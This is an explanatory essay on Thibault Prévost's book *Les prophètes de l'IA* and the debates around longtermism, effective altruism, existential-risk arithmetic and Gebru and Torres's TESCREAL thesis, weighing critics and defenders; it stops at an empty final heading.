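# Thibault Prévost's critique of longtermism, effective altruism and the TESCREAL bundle

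## The book, its author and the movements it names

Thibault Prévost is a French freelance journalist who covers new technologies. He writes for several French media outlets, including Arrêt sur images, a subscription media-criticism site where his column is called "Clic gauche" (left click). Lux Éditeur, a Montréal publisher, released his 216-page book *Les prophètes de l'IA* on 3 October 2024. Its subtitle means "Why Silicon Valley is selling us the apocalypse". Prévost (2024) argues that talk of an AI apocalypse serves the people who build AI. He sees three currents of thought behind this talk: transhumanism (the wish to overcome human biological limits through technology), effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority).

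Prévost writes openly from the political left. In his August column *Tout le monde déteste l'algorithme*, Prévost (2026) welcomed the spread of protest against AI and data centres, called Silicon Valley's project deadly, and urged the French left to take up the criticism of technology before the presidential election.

The events of 2023 prompted Prévost's critique. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter whose signatories, including Elon Musk, asked every laboratory to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's best model. They warned of "digital minds" that might threaten humanity's future, a fear that a contributor to the French online review La Vie des idées (2025) classes as mythology. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind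 and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Lux presents these events as a single scene, in which the people who had developed the software and grown richer from it announced that it could wipe everyone out and called for a moratorium. The signatories don't all fit that description. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not sign the March letter, and the May statement he signed does not call for a moratorium. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018, but he did ask for a pause while setting up a competitor, xAI, that same spring. Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher and one of the founders of modern machine learning, signed both texts, and Prévost's suspicion fits him less well than it fits Altman and Musk.

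### The thesis in steps

Prévost begins by arguing that AI start-ups now attract investors by telling them that the end times are near, and that AI will become so intelligent that it will be divine, able to save humanity or annihilate it. In his account, the rest of the technology industry has adopted the same religious language, and now offers customers metamorphosis and the end of history instead of the progress and the future it once promised.

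The prophets in Prévost's account form a "congregation" made up mostly of white men from the university and business elite, trained at Stanford, Oxford, Harvard or MIT. They work as engineers, researchers, philosophers, executives and investors, and almost every week one of them makes a prophecy in the press.

The third step of Prévost's argument explains why the oracles predict catastrophe. A man who announces that his product may end the world is also claiming to have the most powerful product ever made. Prévost argues that the oracles want the public to believe they are all-powerful because this helps them impose the power they really have. He calls the result a mixture of authoritarianism and ultracapitalism. He concludes that AI cannot end the world, whatever its makers say, and that the real danger is what its owners can do to civil society and people's freedoms.

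These steps need different kinds of support. Anyone can check the prophets' universities and job titles, but their motives are harder to establish. Prévost's two main images of them, the prophet and the salesman, conflict on this point because only the prophet must believe his message. If the executives sincerely fear what they are building, the prestige they gain from saying so may be a by-product rather than a plan. The claim that AI cannot end the world is about the technology, so evidence about motives cannot settle it. Companies that sell burglar alarms profit from the fear of burglary, but burglaries still happen. A seller's interest is a good reason to seek other people's assessments, which may or may not support the seller's warning.

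### Doomers and builders under one name

Prévost notes that some call these people doomers and others call them techno-oligarchs. In the book, he calls them all prophets. That choice shapes much of what follows, because the people called doomers and those called techno-oligarchs disagree about whether to keep building AI.

Baba Aissa (2026), in *Ils prédisent l'apocalypse par l'IA, c'est quoi les AI doomers ?*, traces the term "doomer" to internet meme culture and finds that it now names a school of thought with adherents inside the largest AI laboratories. This supports Prévost to a degree, since some people who fear AI work for the companies that build it. Others want the work to end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, declined to sign the March 2023 letter because he thought a six-month pause asked for far too little. The same month, a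 Twitter user asked him how many people could die to prevent a hostile superintelligence. He answered that there only needed to be enough survivors "to form a viable reproductive population". Genetic Literacy Project's *Longtermism and AI* (2023) reproduces the exchange. Readers may find his answer appalling, but it is hard to read as an advertisement for an AI product.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, is harder to fit under the single label. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about extinction, and his resignation brought the word "doomer" back into the French press. Prévost responded in his column that such panics delight the industry. He may be right that the industry benefits, but it can do so even when the person giving the warning wants the industry stopped.

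Williams (2026) shares part of Prévost's complaint but draws the opposite conclusion about the danger. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to machines, and wants humanists to lead the effort to stop AI. The American state has its own quarrel with the doomers. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, a piece in the student newspaper of Imperial College London, describes a September 2026 post in which an X account linked to the Department of War declared that "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". That post would be strange if fear of extinction were simply the ideology of American technological power.

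Prévost has a reason for using a common name, since Yudkowsky and Altman both believe, and have spent years telling the public, that AI will soon decide the fate of the species. Readers who reject that premise will see their disagreement as a doctrinal dispute within one religion, but anyone who thinks it might be true will care very much which of the two prevails.

### Guillaud's review and the book's reception

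Hubert Guillaud wrote the fullest French response, a review of the book in the online publication Dans les algorithmes on 8 November 2024. Framablog, the blog of the free-software association Framasoft, republished the review in 2025. Guillaud reads the book as describing a political programme that prolongs religion, capitalism and colonialism. In his reading, predictions of apocalypse are a means of government, because people who accept that the end is near and that only a few experts can avert it also accept those experts' authority.

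Two of Guillaud's three terms are prominent in the publisher's presentation, which refers to oracles and ultracapitalism. Guillaud emphasizes the third, colonialism, more than the publisher does. It fits Prévost's later writing, since his August 2026 column describes protest against AI as a movement of the Global South that has now also reached the West.

Guillaud was already sympathetic to Prévost's position when he reviewed the book. He was editor-in-chief of InternetActu, a French site on digital culture, for many years. In a 2022 interview published by Souveraine Tech as *Tous les rouages du numérique, du sol au plafond*, he argued that every part of the digital world serves to radicalise capitalism, and said that the world is always chasing money with its new tools. His review is therefore a good guide to Prévost's argument, but its approval is weak evidence that the argument is right.

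Others made this argument before the book appeared, and it has spread since. In October 2023 the Genetic Literacy Project published a complaint that Musk and Altman had signed extinction warnings although they stood to benefit by arguing that only their products could save humanity. In *IA : à qui profite la peur de la fin du monde ?*, an article for the French outlet Blast, Benoit (2026) argued that AI companies profit from keeping "existential risk" vague, because the phrase attracts investors, helps the companies write their own rules and draws attention away from energy use and threatened jobs. In Britain, the science writer Philip Ball argued similarly in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that extinction by AI is a story the industry itself has imposed.

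AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, offers a more cautious criticism. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that talk of salvation and talk of doom both weaken the effort to govern AI. Yet they take the long-term risks of very powerful AI seriously, along with the short-term ones. They want companies held to account without anyone first having to show that catastrophe is impossible. Prévost's argument about power doesn't depend on that claim either, and the claim would be much harder to prove than the argument itself.

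### Five terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term **existential risk** its standard meaning in a 2002 paper. He defined it as a risk that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A thought experiment that Derek Parfit published in 1984 explains why philosophers single out extinction. As the hosts of the podcast Bio(un)ethical present it, the experiment compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit judged the difference between the second and third outcomes to be much greater than that between the first and second, because only the third prevents all later generations from existing. In Prévost's scheme, existential risk plays the part of the apocalypse in a sermon. Bostrom's definition also covers a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if it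 killed no one, so the seizure of power that Prévost fears would count as an existential risk if it became permanent.

**AGI**, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997, and the researchers Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Ben Goertzel popularised it in the following decade. AGI corresponds to the near-divine machine Prévost describes. The contributor to La Vie des idées responds to this image by citing the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who criticised the "mythical representation of the robot", the habit of treating machines as doubles of human beings with a soul and a separate existence. Simondon's criticism is sound but limited to the inner life that people attribute to machines. A system without a soul could still do most intellectual work as well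 as a person, and be dangerous.

**Transhumanism** takes its name from the title of a 1957 essay by the biologist Julian Huxley. The philosopher Max More gave it its modern form in 1990, and in 1998 Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. Herbrechter (2025), in *Qui était l'humain?*, describes it as a "philosophy" (the quotation marks are in the original) that aims to augment human beings until they are immortal or nearly so. It is the source of the hopeful half of the prophecy that Prévost hears in the industry's sales talk, the promise of metamorphosis.

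**Effective altruism** took shape at Oxford. In 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. In 2011 they and their colleagues voted to include "effective altruism" in the name of a new umbrella organisation. The movement first focused on global poverty, and its method leads to AI only if one adds premises about how likely a catastrophe is and how much future lives count. It remains obscure to many French readers. Puel (2026), in *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?*, introduces it as both the most influential and the least known philosophy of the AI revolution. Prévost's congregation includes philosophers and Oxford graduates as well as executives, and many of them met through this movement.

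**Longtermism** is the youngest of the five. MacAskill and Ord coined the word around 2017, and in 2019 MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, also at Oxford, set out the strong version, which holds that improving the far future is the most important moral priority. Prévost uses longtermism to explain why intelligent people would rank a speculative extinction above harms that are already happening. AFP similarly reports, in *The fight over a 'dangerous' ideology shaping AI debate* (Hürriyet Daily News), that longtermism helped to centre the AI debate on extinction, which critics say distracts from data theft and biased algorithms. The best-known of those critics is Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist who coined the acronym TESCREAL with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru in 2023 for a bundle of seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism.

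## From longtermism and effective altruism to AI risk

Effective altruists came to AI through a method for choosing between causes. They compare problems by scale (how much good a solution would do), neglect (how little money and work the problem already attracts) and tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring). The ranking can be written as a product of three ratios: the good done per share of the problem solved, the share solved per percentage increase in resources, and the percentage increase in resources per extra dollar. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar.

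In global health this method favours cheap, well-tested measures such as bed nets against malaria, and preventing extinction is a less obvious fit. *The case for reducing existential risks*, published by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that MacAskill co-founded, starts from the premise that only a civilisation that survives has a chance to solve its other problems. AI risk also looked neglected, since the organisation estimated in 2022 that only about 400 people were working directly on preventing an AI catastrophe. Governments have since begun to fund such work, which weakens that reason. Tractability was always doubtful, because nobody can measure whether a grant has prevented an extinction. The case for working on AI risk therefore depends mostly on the scale of the problem.

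### Bostrom's sum

The usual figure for scale comes from Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. He presents these as simplifying assumptions and doesn't try to prove them.

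Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, a change far too small for anyone to detect, lowers its probability by 10^-8. In expectation, this saves 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives, or a hundred million. An expectation is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability, a calculation insurers use to price policies.

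At about $4,000 a life, a million dollars spent on bed nets saves 250 people. If 10 quadrillion future lives are at stake, the same million spent on AI safety does as much good if it lowers the risk of extinction by one part in forty trillion, and any larger reduction does more. Harms that AI already does, such as a welfare algorithm wrongly cutting off thousands of families, also look small by this calculation.

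Bostrom listed machine intelligence as one of several new technologies that could threaten humanity, alongside biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology. He argued that humanity has survived asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so they probably won't end it in the next hundred, but it has no such record with new technologies. Later writers ranked AI as the greatest risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in ten from AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics.

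A larger estimate in the same paper counts minds running on computers and reaches 10^52 lives. Bostrom gives this figure only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and concludes that reducing the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point would still be worth 10^20 lives. His own inputs give 10^30, which is ten billion times larger, but the error does not change his conclusion. A defender can call that robustness, but it also means that almost no error in the inputs could have changed the conclusion.

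Bostrom's "maxipok" rule tells people to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. He calls it only a rule of thumb, since there are other moral ends. But he also complains of altruism wasted on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", and suggests that if someone saved a billion lives, the indirect effect on existential risk, for better or worse, would almost certainly matter more than the lives.

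### Strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill made this way of thinking a general thesis in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, circulated in 2019 and revised in 2021. They hold that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near term. They separately claim that people ought to choose such options. The 2019 version added that one could often begin by ignoring effects in the first hundred or even thousand years. They dropped that sentence from the revision, though critics still quote it.

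Their AI example uses deliberately cautious inputs. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1 per cent and suppose that a billion dollars of careful spending would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes, which lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points. On their main estimate of 10^24 future lives, every $100 spent this way does as much good as saving a trillion people. On their most restricted estimate, 10^14 lives, $100 still does as much good as saving a hundred people, while $100 spent on bed nets saves a fortieth of a life.

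Greaves and MacAskill reply to several objections in advance. Some philosophers think that morality asks us to make existing people happy but gives us no reason to create more happy people, which would remove most of the 10^24 future lives from the calculation. Greaves and MacAskill answer that AI could also lock in bad living conditions for whoever comes after us, for instance under a permanent bad government, and that this matters even to someone who sees no loss in people never being born. They concede that their case is weakest in its cost-effectiveness figures, its handling of our ignorance about distant effects, and its reliance on small probabilities of huge gains.

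### What Prévost objects to

Prévost says little against any single step of this reasoning, but he objects to what powerful people do with it. Lux Éditeur's *Foreign Rights*, a summary for foreign buyers, describes the techno-oligarchs as "child kings" who play messiah to keep the public in awe and retain control of AI. On this account, the harm to people alive now is political, because they lose their say over the technology. In his September column, *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, Prévost (2026) lists probabilities of extinction among the ingredients of a media panic, alongside a story about hacking by a "civilisation" of machines. The subtitle calls the episode a journalistic failure.

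Prévost treats the reasoning as religion because of the story around it. His book's jacket places that story, with its near-divine machine, in a Silicon Valley that has long produced "eccentric spiritualities". The comparison has some merit. Bostrom's calculation resembles Pascal's wager, in which a modest sacrifice now gives a small chance of an almost unlimited good, and both arguments can justify nearly any sacrifice once someone accepts the size of the reward. But Bostrom sets out his assumptions one by one, and a reader can reject any of them without giving up a faith. *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay against Torres in the magazine Asterisk, answers the charge differently. It argues that atheists have looked for meaning and hope in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about doing so. That seems right about the movement's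 ordinary members, but it doesn't defend an executive who uses the same hope to escape regulation.

Critics of effective altruism need not assume bad faith. In *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, Crary (2026) distinguishes philanthropy that launders reputations, as when gas companies advertise their work with conservationists, from honest attempts to do good that still go wrong. She treats effective altruism as an example of the honest kind. If she is right, Prévost could drop his suspicions about motive and keep much of his critique.

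### Are the numbers too big?

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the arithmetic. Introducing their podcast interview with him, *Evidence, uncertainty and existential risk*, Pierson and Gibert say the dispute now influences where billions of dollars and thousands of careers go. In his blog series *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad argues that longtermists have inflated the value of reducing existential risk, and he begins with the figure of 10^16 lives.

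A billion years is ten million centuries, and all 10^16 lives will be lived only if humanity survives every century. To have even a one in a hundred million chance of that, it must keep the average risk per century below about two in a million. Ord's estimate for the present century is one in six, some ninety thousand times higher. If the "mere" millionth of a percentage point refers to the whole billion years, it therefore requires the world to be almost perfectly safe for all that time.

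Bostrom may have meant only the risk in the near future, a case for which Thorstad has a simple model. It assumes that every century carries the same risk r and that each century humanity survives is worth v. The expected value of the whole future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is five centuries' worth at a risk of one in six. Removing this century's risk completely adds v, one more century's worth, however long the future might have been, because the danger returns in every later century. With a billion people alive at a time, v is a billion lives, and cutting this century's risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth about sixty lives instead of a hundred million.

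The result is awkward for longtermists because many of them are pessimists, and the more dangerous they think each century is, the less they gain by getting through this one. They usually answer that we live in a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will fall to almost nothing if humanity gets through the next century or two. The enormous future would then count in the calculation again. Some expect settlements on other planets to reduce the risk, and others expect a well-behaved superintelligence to do it. Their case for this is thin, and it has to show that risk will fall by a factor of many thousands and stay that low for millions of years. Prévost's religious vocabulary is most apt for the version that relies on superintelligence, because the machine that might annihilate humanity also has to save it.

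### Tiny probabilities

If the numbers are right, should we prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^16 lives to the certainty of saving nine thousand? Anyone who multiplies the probability by the number of lives has to say yes, because the expected number saved is ten thousand. Yudkowsky gave this problem its popular name, "Pascal's mugging", in 2007. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an unimaginably large benefit in return. If the promised benefit is big enough, the same reasoning implies that you should hand over the wallet, even though you are nearly certain he is lying. Philosophers call a theory with this implication fanatical.

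The mugging is harder to escape than it looks. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, both philosophers with ties to effective altruism, ask us to start with a certain good and trade it for a slightly less likely but vastly greater one. The trade looks sensible, but if we keep making such trades, we end up with a negligible chance of something gigantic. To avoid that, we must at some step turn down an enormous gain because of a trivial extra risk of getting nothing. Every theory of choice under uncertainty must accept one of these results or give up consistency between its rankings. The mugging is therefore a problem for everyone, not just longtermists, and a reason to distrust a policy that rests on multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous values.

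They also reply that AI isn't an extreme case. They grant that one donor may change the odds by a trillionth, but say the danger itself is far more likely than that. The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (September 2026) that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, though he judged current models low-risk. Prévost has reason to be wary of this figure, since it is the personal judgement of an employee of a company that builds AI, but it isn't a tiny probability.

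### Counting only the living

At probabilities like these, the case for reducing AI risk may not depend on the far future. If each of the 8 billion people now alive has a 1 per cent risk of death, that is 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War, without counting anyone unborn. Hubinger's 10 per cent would make it 800 million.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley developed the point in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They work within the longtermist tradition but think its best-known argument goes too far for a democracy, because it would have governments impose extreme sacrifices on the present generation for the sake of later ones. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which officials already use for road safety, supports spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments now do. They suggest that the United States could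 lower existential risk by a tenth of a percentage point over a decade for at most $400 billion. In a population of 330 million, that would save an expected 330,000 American lives. American regulators value a statistical life at around $10 million, so the benefit is some $3 trillion before any discount for time. The weakest part of this calculation is the size of the risk reduction, which is a guess.

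A private donor who must choose between AI and malaria faces a tougher comparison. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious inputs, a billion dollars spent on AI safety saves an expected 80,000 people alive today, or one for every $12,500. Bed nets save a life for $4,000. If the chance of catastrophe is Hubinger's 10 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent, and the other inputs stay the same, the cost per life saved through AI safety falls to $125. A donor therefore needs to count future generations to justify putting AI first only if they think the danger is small.

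This weakens the link Prévost draws between longtermism and the fear of AI. Longtermists did much to bring AI risk to public attention, and their theory explains why some of them worried about it when the odds looked remote. But someone who has never heard of longtermism, or who despises it, can fear AI for the sake of her own children. She can't ignore the probability, though. If the chance of extinction is one in a billion, the expected deaths are eight among people alive today and ten million in Bostrom's future. Without longtermism, the argument therefore depends on evidence about the machines.

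### AlgorithmWatch's case

Loi and colleagues think longtermists lack that evidence. In their 2025 paper for AlgorithmWatch, they accept that future people matter and that we should try to leave them a decent world, but they reject what longtermists build on those premises, for three reasons.

Loi and colleagues begin with determinism. They argue that people who assume AGI is coming treat a policy choice as already settled, and so ask how to align the machine instead of whether to build it. This fairly describes some laboratory executives. It fits Yudkowsky badly, although Loi and colleagues cite him as a pessimistic determinist. The article they cite demands that AI development be shut down, which would make no sense if the outcome were inevitable.

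The next complaint is false precision. Expected-value theory works well with frequencies, such as the results of many coin tosses, but probabilities of AGI come from asking experts for their opinions. Bostrom admits that estimates of existential risk rely heavily on subjective judgement, but he treats this uncertainty as a reason for more concern. If a study puts a danger at one in a billion, and there is one chance in a thousand that the study is badly wrong, most of the real danger comes from the chance that it is wrong. Similarly, an empty cave is unsafe if you can't tell whether a lion lives there. His argument works against anyone who is sure that AI is harmless, but it doesn't justify calculating to twenty decimal places. The same uncertainty applies to whether any particular grant would make things better or worse.

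Loi and colleagues also deny that the calculation is neutral. A method that only adds up benefits has no place for rights or dignity, which aren't quantities, even if a policy against extinction looks apolitical because nearly everyone opposes extinction. The method may also favour dangers with short causal chains. They describe a longer chain, in which violations of human rights erode democracy, states then fail to cooperate, and humanity can no longer deal with threats to its existence. They think this path to collapse is about as plausible as misaligned AI but gets much less attention, though they admit that the bias towards short chains still needs empirical study. A longtermist could accept the whole chain and add it to the list of existential risks.

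They propose replacing the calculation with work that starts from rights: assessments of how AI systems affect people's fundamental rights, investigations of data centres and of the workers who train AI, and a say for the communities affected. They are willing to use forecasting methods as long as the numbers don't obscure questions of justice. This approach still addresses extinction. We can see without any calculation that a company would wrong all 8 billion people if it exposed them to a 1 per cent risk of death without asking them.

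## The TESCREAL argument of Gebru and Torres

Loi and colleagues complain that the industry asks how to align AGI instead of whether to build it. Gebru and Torres ask why anyone wants to build it. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the online journal First Monday in April 2024, they trace this desire to seven overlapping movements and, through them, to twentieth-century eugenics.

Gebru became known for studying bias in AI systems. She lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, and then founded DAIR, a research institute independent of the big companies. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 public conversation, Torres explains that the acronym began as a way to save space. The same people appeared in the draft under several movements, and listing the movements after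 every name made it unreadable.

### The other four letters

Extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism. Max More and a small circle in California launched it around 1990 and named it after "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy, or decay. Extropians expected technology to end ageing and keep improving human beings without limit.

Singularitarians expect a "singularity", which usually means an intelligence explosion. Once an AI is good enough at designing AI, it builds a better version of itself, which builds a better one still, until the result is, in Torres's comparison, as far above us as we are above cockroaches. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the process in 1965.

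Cosmism began in nineteenth-century Russia with Nikolai Fyodorov, who wanted science to raise the dead and settle space. Gebru and Torres mean a modern version, which Ben Goertzel set out in a 2010 manifesto and whose followers hope to re-engineer the universe. Ozy Brennan, who wrote the essay against Torres in Asterisk, points out that without the C the letters could be rearranged to spell REALEST, and calls cosmism a near-synonym for extropianism.

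Rationalism here refers to a community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing and the website LessWrong, not to the philosophy of Descartes. Its members study probability and cognitive bias to reason and decide better. Torres thinks the community treats emotion as an enemy, and cites Yudkowsky's view that torturing one person for fifty years is better than letting an unimaginably large number of people each get a speck in the eye.

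### People, ancestors and posthumans

The easiest link to check is the overlap in people. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, took part in the extropian movement, wrote a book about superintelligence and helped to found longtermism. His Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Goertzel, the cosmist, also edited the first book titled "Artificial General Intelligence", in 2007. Gebru says that reading him changed her view of the subject, because he openly wanted AGI to create beings that go beyond humans.

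Bostrom is unusually well connected, though, and tracing a movement's links through its best-connected member will make any movement look close-knit. R. U. Sirius, a writer long associated with transhumanism, interviewed Torres for Goertzel's magazine and asked whether many people really accept the whole bundle. Gebru and Torres's argument doesn't require that they do. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reports their claim that these ideologies drive the race to AGI even if some of the people trying to build it don't share them.

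Their second link is ancestry. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock by controlling who had children. Its followers encouraged births among people they thought fit and tried to prevent them among the rest. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave. A second wave came with genetic engineering, which was expected to do in one generation what would take many generations of selective breeding. They place transhumanism in the second wave and trace it back to the first through Huxley, the biologist who named it and who became president of Britain's Eugenics Society in 1959.

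Transhumanists answer that eugenics was horrific because it was coercive, and that they would leave the choice to individuals and parents. Philosophers call this "liberal eugenics". Torres expects it to be illiberal in practice, which is plausible, because if most children at a school had paid-for improvements, parents who refused them would be putting their own child at a disadvantage. But that social pressure is still far less coercive than forced sterilization by the state.

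Gebru and Torres also argue that the attitudes survived along with the idea. They cite the movements' preoccupation with IQ and some members' approval of Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his claims about race and intelligence. Further evidence comes from Bostrom, who sent a racist message to an extropian mailing list in 1996 and apologised for it in 2023. His 2002 paper on existential risk lists "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people will outbreed the rest, but adds that IQ scores have been rising and that evolution is too slow for the problem to matter.

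The charge fits some parts of TESCREAL much better than others. It is strong for transhumanism, which was named by the eugenicist Julian Huxley. Effective altruism owes more to Peter Singer's 1972 essay on famine than to Huxley. Torres points out that Singer later defended ending the lives of some severely disabled newborns, which is a real connection to the old question of whose life is worth living. Gebru's own argument, that eugenicists also wanted to do the most good possible, is weaker, because the people who eradicated smallpox wanted the same thing.

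The third link is a shared picture of the future, in which people merge with machines or give way to them, live for as long as they like, and spread through space in enormous numbers. Prévost finds the same metamorphosis in the industry's sales talk. This link extends the argument from breeding to software. Software has no genes, so AGI can't be eugenics in Galton's sense, but Gebru and Torres argue that the pursuit of AGI retains the habit of ranking beings by intelligence and the wish to make a superior one, a "machine-god". This similarity between two ambitions is looser than the "direct" link Gebru says they found.

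### Why they call AGI unsafe

Their practical conclusion relies on the principle that engineers test a product against its purpose. A bridge has to carry a stated load, and a drug has to treat a stated illness without doing worse harm. AGI has no stated purpose, since its makers want it to do anything a person can do, so nobody can write a test that would show it to be safe. Gebru and Torres call such systems "unscoped". Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* points out that the builders don't agree on what they are building. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by whether it outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which is a measure of usefulness and is little help to a safety engineer.

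Gebru and Torres argue that the pursuit of AGI does harm even if nobody ever achieves it. Companies train models on datasets too big for anyone to document or understand. The electricity use and the faulty outputs do the most harm to people who are already badly off. Describing software as almost human makes it easier for companies to disown what it does, and describing their mission as safety lets them present themselves as guardians while releasing unsafe products. They want researchers to work instead on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols".

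An engineer who had never heard of the extropians could make the same case without citing Galton or Huxley, and it would persuade many readers who dismiss an argument once it mentions eugenics.

This argument has problems of its own. An ordinary computer is unscoped too, so we test the specific uses people make of it. A hospital checks the program that calculates its doses without asking whether computing in general is safe. General AI models could be tested the same way, one use at a time. But a chatbot will also give medical advice to someone at home, a use that no hospital has checked, and its maker profits from that conversation as well. Narrow systems can also do terrible harm. The Dutch tax authority's software for spotting fraud in childcare benefits had one well-defined task, and it helped to ruin thousands of families. A defined task makes testing possible, but somebody still has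 to do the testing and act on the result.

### Does the bundle hold together?

Writing in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Brennan doesn't deny that the movements overlap, but objects that Torres treats the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone taking part in it. An effective altruist can find the arguments about AI convincing without having any interest in living forever or colonising space. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist.

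Torres thinks the bundle is dangerous as well as real. They left longtermism partly because they had read about utopian movements that turned violent. These movements combined a vision of paradise with the belief that good ends justify harsh means, and Torres saw the same combination among longtermists. Bostrom had called the worst disasters of the twentieth century "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

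Brennan replies that moral philosophers discuss repugnant choices as part of their work, and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on them. Members have a phrase, "getting off the crazy train", for refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion. Brennan admits that they can't say what principle they use to decide when to get off. The safeguard is therefore their own good sense, which the people in Torres's history books lacked.

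Brennan also argues that the disagreement is really about facts. Ord puts the chance that climate change destroys humanity's future at one in a thousand, far below his one in ten for AI. Anyone who believes those figures will worry more about AI, while anyone who thinks AI is harmless will worry more about the climate. "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it", Brennan writes. That is about right for a risk of one in ten, but too strong for very small probabilities, where counting future people can reverse the ranking.

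James Hughes and Eli Sennesh attacked the thesis from the left in a 2023 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. They likened it to a conspiracy theory because it fuses philosophies with mutually exclusive tenets, and said it erases transhumanism's left-wing history. That history includes the communist physicist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined human brains in mechanical bodies living in space colonies, and his fellow Marxist J. B. S. Haldane, who had predicted the artificial womb a few years earlier.

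Left-wing origins do not refute the eugenics charge, however, because some eugenicists were also on the left. In 1939 Haldane, Huxley and the American geneticist Hermann Muller signed a manifesto arguing that society could improve the population's genes only after it had given everyone equal economic and social opportunities. Hughes's example does show that transhumanism has no fixed politics. He founded his institute with Bostrom, so any chart of personal connections would link them, but he has spent decades arguing for public provision and democratic control of the technologies that other transhumanists would leave to the market.

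Calling the argument a conspiracy theory is unfair in one respect, because conspiracy theories need a secret, and Gebru and Torres work from published books, manifestos and conference programmes. The comparison is stronger as a criticism of their method. If agreement between two members shows that the bundle exists, and disagreement between them is treated as a dispute within it, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against the bundle's existence.

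The philosopher Seth Lazar calls the thesis highly polemical and says it ignores other strands in the history of AI. The researchers who gave the field its name in 1955 already hoped to simulate every feature of intelligence, more than thirty years before anyone called himself an extropian. Torres replied that "polemical" is in the eye of the beholder, which doesn't answer the historical point. The bundle may explain why certain people founded certain companies in the 2010s, but it can't be the only source of the ambition to simulate intelligence, which is older than most of the bundle.

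### If the ancestry is right

Even if Gebru and Torres have the lineage exactly right, it would not follow that AGI is impossible, that it is safe, or that nobody should want it. Galton also introduced the idea of regression to statistics, and his disciple Karl Pearson developed the correlation coefficient while promoting eugenics. Researchers who measure racial bias in algorithms use both men's methods every day, and the origins of those methods don't make the results less valid. Philosophers call rejecting a belief because of where it came from the genetic fallacy.

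A good reply is that origins can explain which questions people ask. Researchers in a field whose founders prized intelligence above everything will probably ask how clever their machines are before they ask who labels the data and for what wage. Gebru says that CNN asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, about her warnings over language models, and he called her concerns minuscule beside his own. She also argues that the cosmic view flatters rich men, since a factory owner who holds it can regard racial discrimination on his production line as a small matter next to the survival of the species.

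This is persuasive as an account of attention, but it doesn't settle whether Hinton's fear is justified, and it doesn't easily explain how he came to hold it. Gebru herself says that neither he nor Bengio belonged to the bundle. She traces Bengio's change of mind to a conversation with Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, and wonders whether scientists take up such fears to feel important. Perhaps some do, but Bengio has published his reasons, and a guess about his psychology doesn't refute them.

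### Halt or accelerate

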